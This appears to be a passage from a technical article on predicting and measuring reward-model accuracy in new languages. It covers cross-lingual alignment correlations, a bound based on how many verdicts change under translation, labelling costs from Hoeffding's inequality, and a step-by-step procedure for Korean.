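The strongest correlations come from parallel data. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl et al., 2026) compares 27 scores of how closely a model's representations match across translations. One is the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation. Unlike D, such a score can indicate a close match even when the two languages are easy to tell apart. Across 44 languages, the best score for each model correlated with accuracy at 0.68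 to 0.97 for topic classification and 0.70 to 0.97 for reading comprehension.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of 27, and the best-performing score differed from model to model. Al Ali and colleagues also warn that the alignment scores and both tests use the same kind of text, which may inflate the correlations.

A high correlation can still leave a large error for any one language. If accuracy varies between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.97 leaves a typical prediction error of 10 × √(1 − 0.97²), or 2.4 points. A correlation of 0.68 leaves an error of 7.3 points, which is larger than the drop in accuracy that translation causes in most recent reward models. Fitting the prediction also requires labelled tests in many other languages.

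*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined individual questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English. In 30 of 33 comparisons, the questions it also answered correctly in another language had representations better aligned with English than those it got wrong in that language, but only eight of these differences were statistically significant.

One of their measures is close to what a reward model needs. A question with two possible answers counts as aligned if each English version is more similar to its own translation than to the translation of the other answer. Write h₁ and h₂ for the English representations and k₁ and k₂ for the translated ones, all scaled to length 1. The two conditions are then

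⟨h₁, k₁⟩ > ⟨h₁, k₂⟩ and ⟨h₂, k₂⟩ > ⟨h₂, k₁⟩.

Adding them gives ⟨h₁ − h₂, k₁ − k₂⟩ > 0. By the formula of Razin and colleagues for a single training step, training on the English pair also moves the scores of the translated pair in the right direction exactly when this inequality holds, provided both pairs have the same label. A developer can check the inequality without knowing which answer people prefer. But it covers only one step on one pair, and the measure can be too lenient. For Hindi story endings, 92.9 per cent of the items at one layer passed, but only 64.9 per cent passed a stricter version.

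Ravisankar and colleagues also showed that the internal states affect the answers. For 148 questions that Llama answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, they replaced part of the internal state for the Italian question with the corresponding part for the English one. Doing this at one middle layer corrected 68.9 per cent of the answers. For 41.2 per cent, the state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter did not work, so the correction in those cases depended on the question's content.

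Attempts to predict the loss for reward models themselves have failed. Wu and colleagues studied transfer between six languages and tested whether sharing any of 123 grammatical and phonological features made a reward model more useful in another language. No feature had a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction only four did, and chance alone would produce about six. With so few languages, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also measured improvements in the trained language model rather than pairwise accuracy.

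### Counting the verdicts that change

With parallel data, the earlier bound based on translations takes a simpler form, worked out here. Suppose each pair exists in English and in translation, with the same label in both. Let a be the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly in English and wrongly in translation, and b the share for which the reverse is true. The loss in accuracy is a − b, and the share of verdicts that change is a + b. Since b cannot be negative,

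loss in accuracy ≤ share of verdicts that change.

By the same argument, a gain can't exceed this share. The bound doesn't require a model class, divergence or λ, and counting the changes doesn't require labels.

Liu and colleagues gave exam questions to three judges, and the results show how close the bound comes to the actual loss. The judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, but the same argument applies to any verdict with two options. All figures are in percentage points.

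| Judge | Languages | Verdicts that change | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Yoruba | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| Jev | seven low-resource languages | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| Jev | Albanian | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | all 22 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6.1 | all 22 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Jev's verdicts in Yoruba agree with its English verdicts 77.5 per cent of the time, which limits the loss to 22.5 points. In the low-resource languages, a is 10.5 points and b is 1.4. In every row the bound is within seven points of the actual loss, and it correctly separates Albanian from Yoruba.

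The English error rate also gives a minimum loss. Only verdicts that were wrong in English can become right, so b is at most the English error, and the loss is at least the share of changed verdicts minus twice that error. Jev's English error was 6.4 per cent, and 22.5 per cent of its verdicts changed in Yoruba, so its loss had to be at least 22.5 − 12.8 = 9.7 points. Its Yoruba accuracy therefore had to lie between 71.1 and 83.9 per cent. The measured accuracy was 74.9 per cent.

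The bound is useful for pairs without labels. For example, a developer could translate real Korean conversations into English and count how often the reward model ranks the two responses differently after translation. If the English pairs already have labels, a developer can copy those labels to the translations and compute the accuracy directly.

Some changes come from the order of the answers rather than the language. When Liu and colleagues reversed the two answers in MENLO pairs, Qwen chose a different answer in 23.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 6.8 per cent for Jev and 5.4 per cent for GPT-6.1. A judge like Qwen should be given each pair in both orders in both languages, or the count of changes will include those caused by order.

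The bound fails if the labels change with the language, unless it adds the share of pairs on which the two groups of readers disagree, as the earlier bound does. A mistranslation that makes the better answer the worse of the two has the same effect as a disagreement between readers.

The bound also covers only the pairs that someone translated. Changed verdicts on translated English questions are weak evidence of how the model handles Korean questions on military service, or slang and spelling mistakes that a translation system would never produce. A model that was inaccurate to begin with, as on the hard exam questions of Son and colleagues, remains inaccurate even if the loss is small.

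### What a direct measurement costs

Target labels settle all of this at once, and a test needs far fewer of them than training does. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy on n independent pairs is within t of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For 95 per cent confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, so a margin of 5 points requires about 740 labelled pairs, a margin of 3 points about 2,050, and a margin of 1 point more than 18,000. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. If accuracy is near 85 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives about 200 pairs for 5 points and 540 for 3.

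Son and colleagues' annotators spent about two and a half minutes on each Korean answer. At that speed a pair takes five minutes, so one reader could label 740 pairs in about 62 hours, or 2,050 pairs in about 171 hours. Having three readers label each of the 740 pairs would take 185 hours in total. By comparison, guaranteeing an estimate of D to within 5 points required about 1.1 billion unlabelled pairs per language in the earlier example.

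The formula assumes independent pairs, so the 740 pairs should come from 740 different prompts. The 818 pairs of Son and colleagues came from only 90 instructions, so they are less informative than 818 independent pairs would be. The margin also applies only to the overall average. A developer who needs the same precision for safety questions has to label another 740 pairs of that kind. Testing several reward models on the same pairs requires fewer additional labels. For ten models, replacing δ with δ/10 raises the requirement from 740 to about 1,200 pairs, and the 5-point margin then holds for all ten at once, including whichever one the developer picks.

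### A procedure for a new language

The following steps, for Korean, use the cheap checks to decide where to spend the annotators' time.

1. **Collect the pairs.** Sample at least 740 prompts from Korean users. The language model that the reward model will train or filter writes two answers to each. Pairs from another source may be easier or harder to rank.

2. **Count the changes.** Translate the pairs into English, run the reward model on both versions and count the verdicts that differ. This costs only computing time. If a fifth of the verdicts change, it makes sense to try another reward model before paying annotators. If hardly any change, the labels are still necessary, because the model may be consistently wrong.

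3. **Ask Korean readers.** They choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the scores. They should label a random sample and not just the pairs with changed verdicts, which would give a misleading accuracy. Having several readers judge some of the pairs shows how much they disagree among themselves.

4. **Look for the cause of a loss.** English-speaking readers judge the translations of the same pairs. Suppose the reward model agrees with them on 88 per cent of the translations and with Korean readers on 80 per cent of the originals, and only 3 per cent of its verdicts change. The changed verdicts explain at most three of the eight points, so the two groups' labels must differ on at least 5 per cent of the sampled pairs. Bilingual readers can then check whether the translations or the preferences are responsible.

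5. **Decide with the margin in mind.** A measured accuracy of 80 per cent on 740 pairs means at least 75. If the developer will accept answers above a fixed score, the cut-off should come from Korean answers, since scores can shift between languages.

6. **Repeat the test when the language model changes.** New answers make new pairs, and accuracy on the old ones may no longer apply.

If the accuracy is too low, the developer can use only the more confident verdicts. On MENLO, Liu and colleagues raised Jev's accuracy from 74.6 to 84.0 per cent by keeping only verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, but this left 47 per cent of the pairs without a verdict. Sending roughly the least confident tenth of verdicts to GPT-6.1 raised accuracy on the exam questions from 89.6 to 92.7 per cent but made no difference on MENLO. Confidence can be misleading in a new language, so the developer should choose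 the threshold on some of the Korean labels and measure accuracy on the rest.
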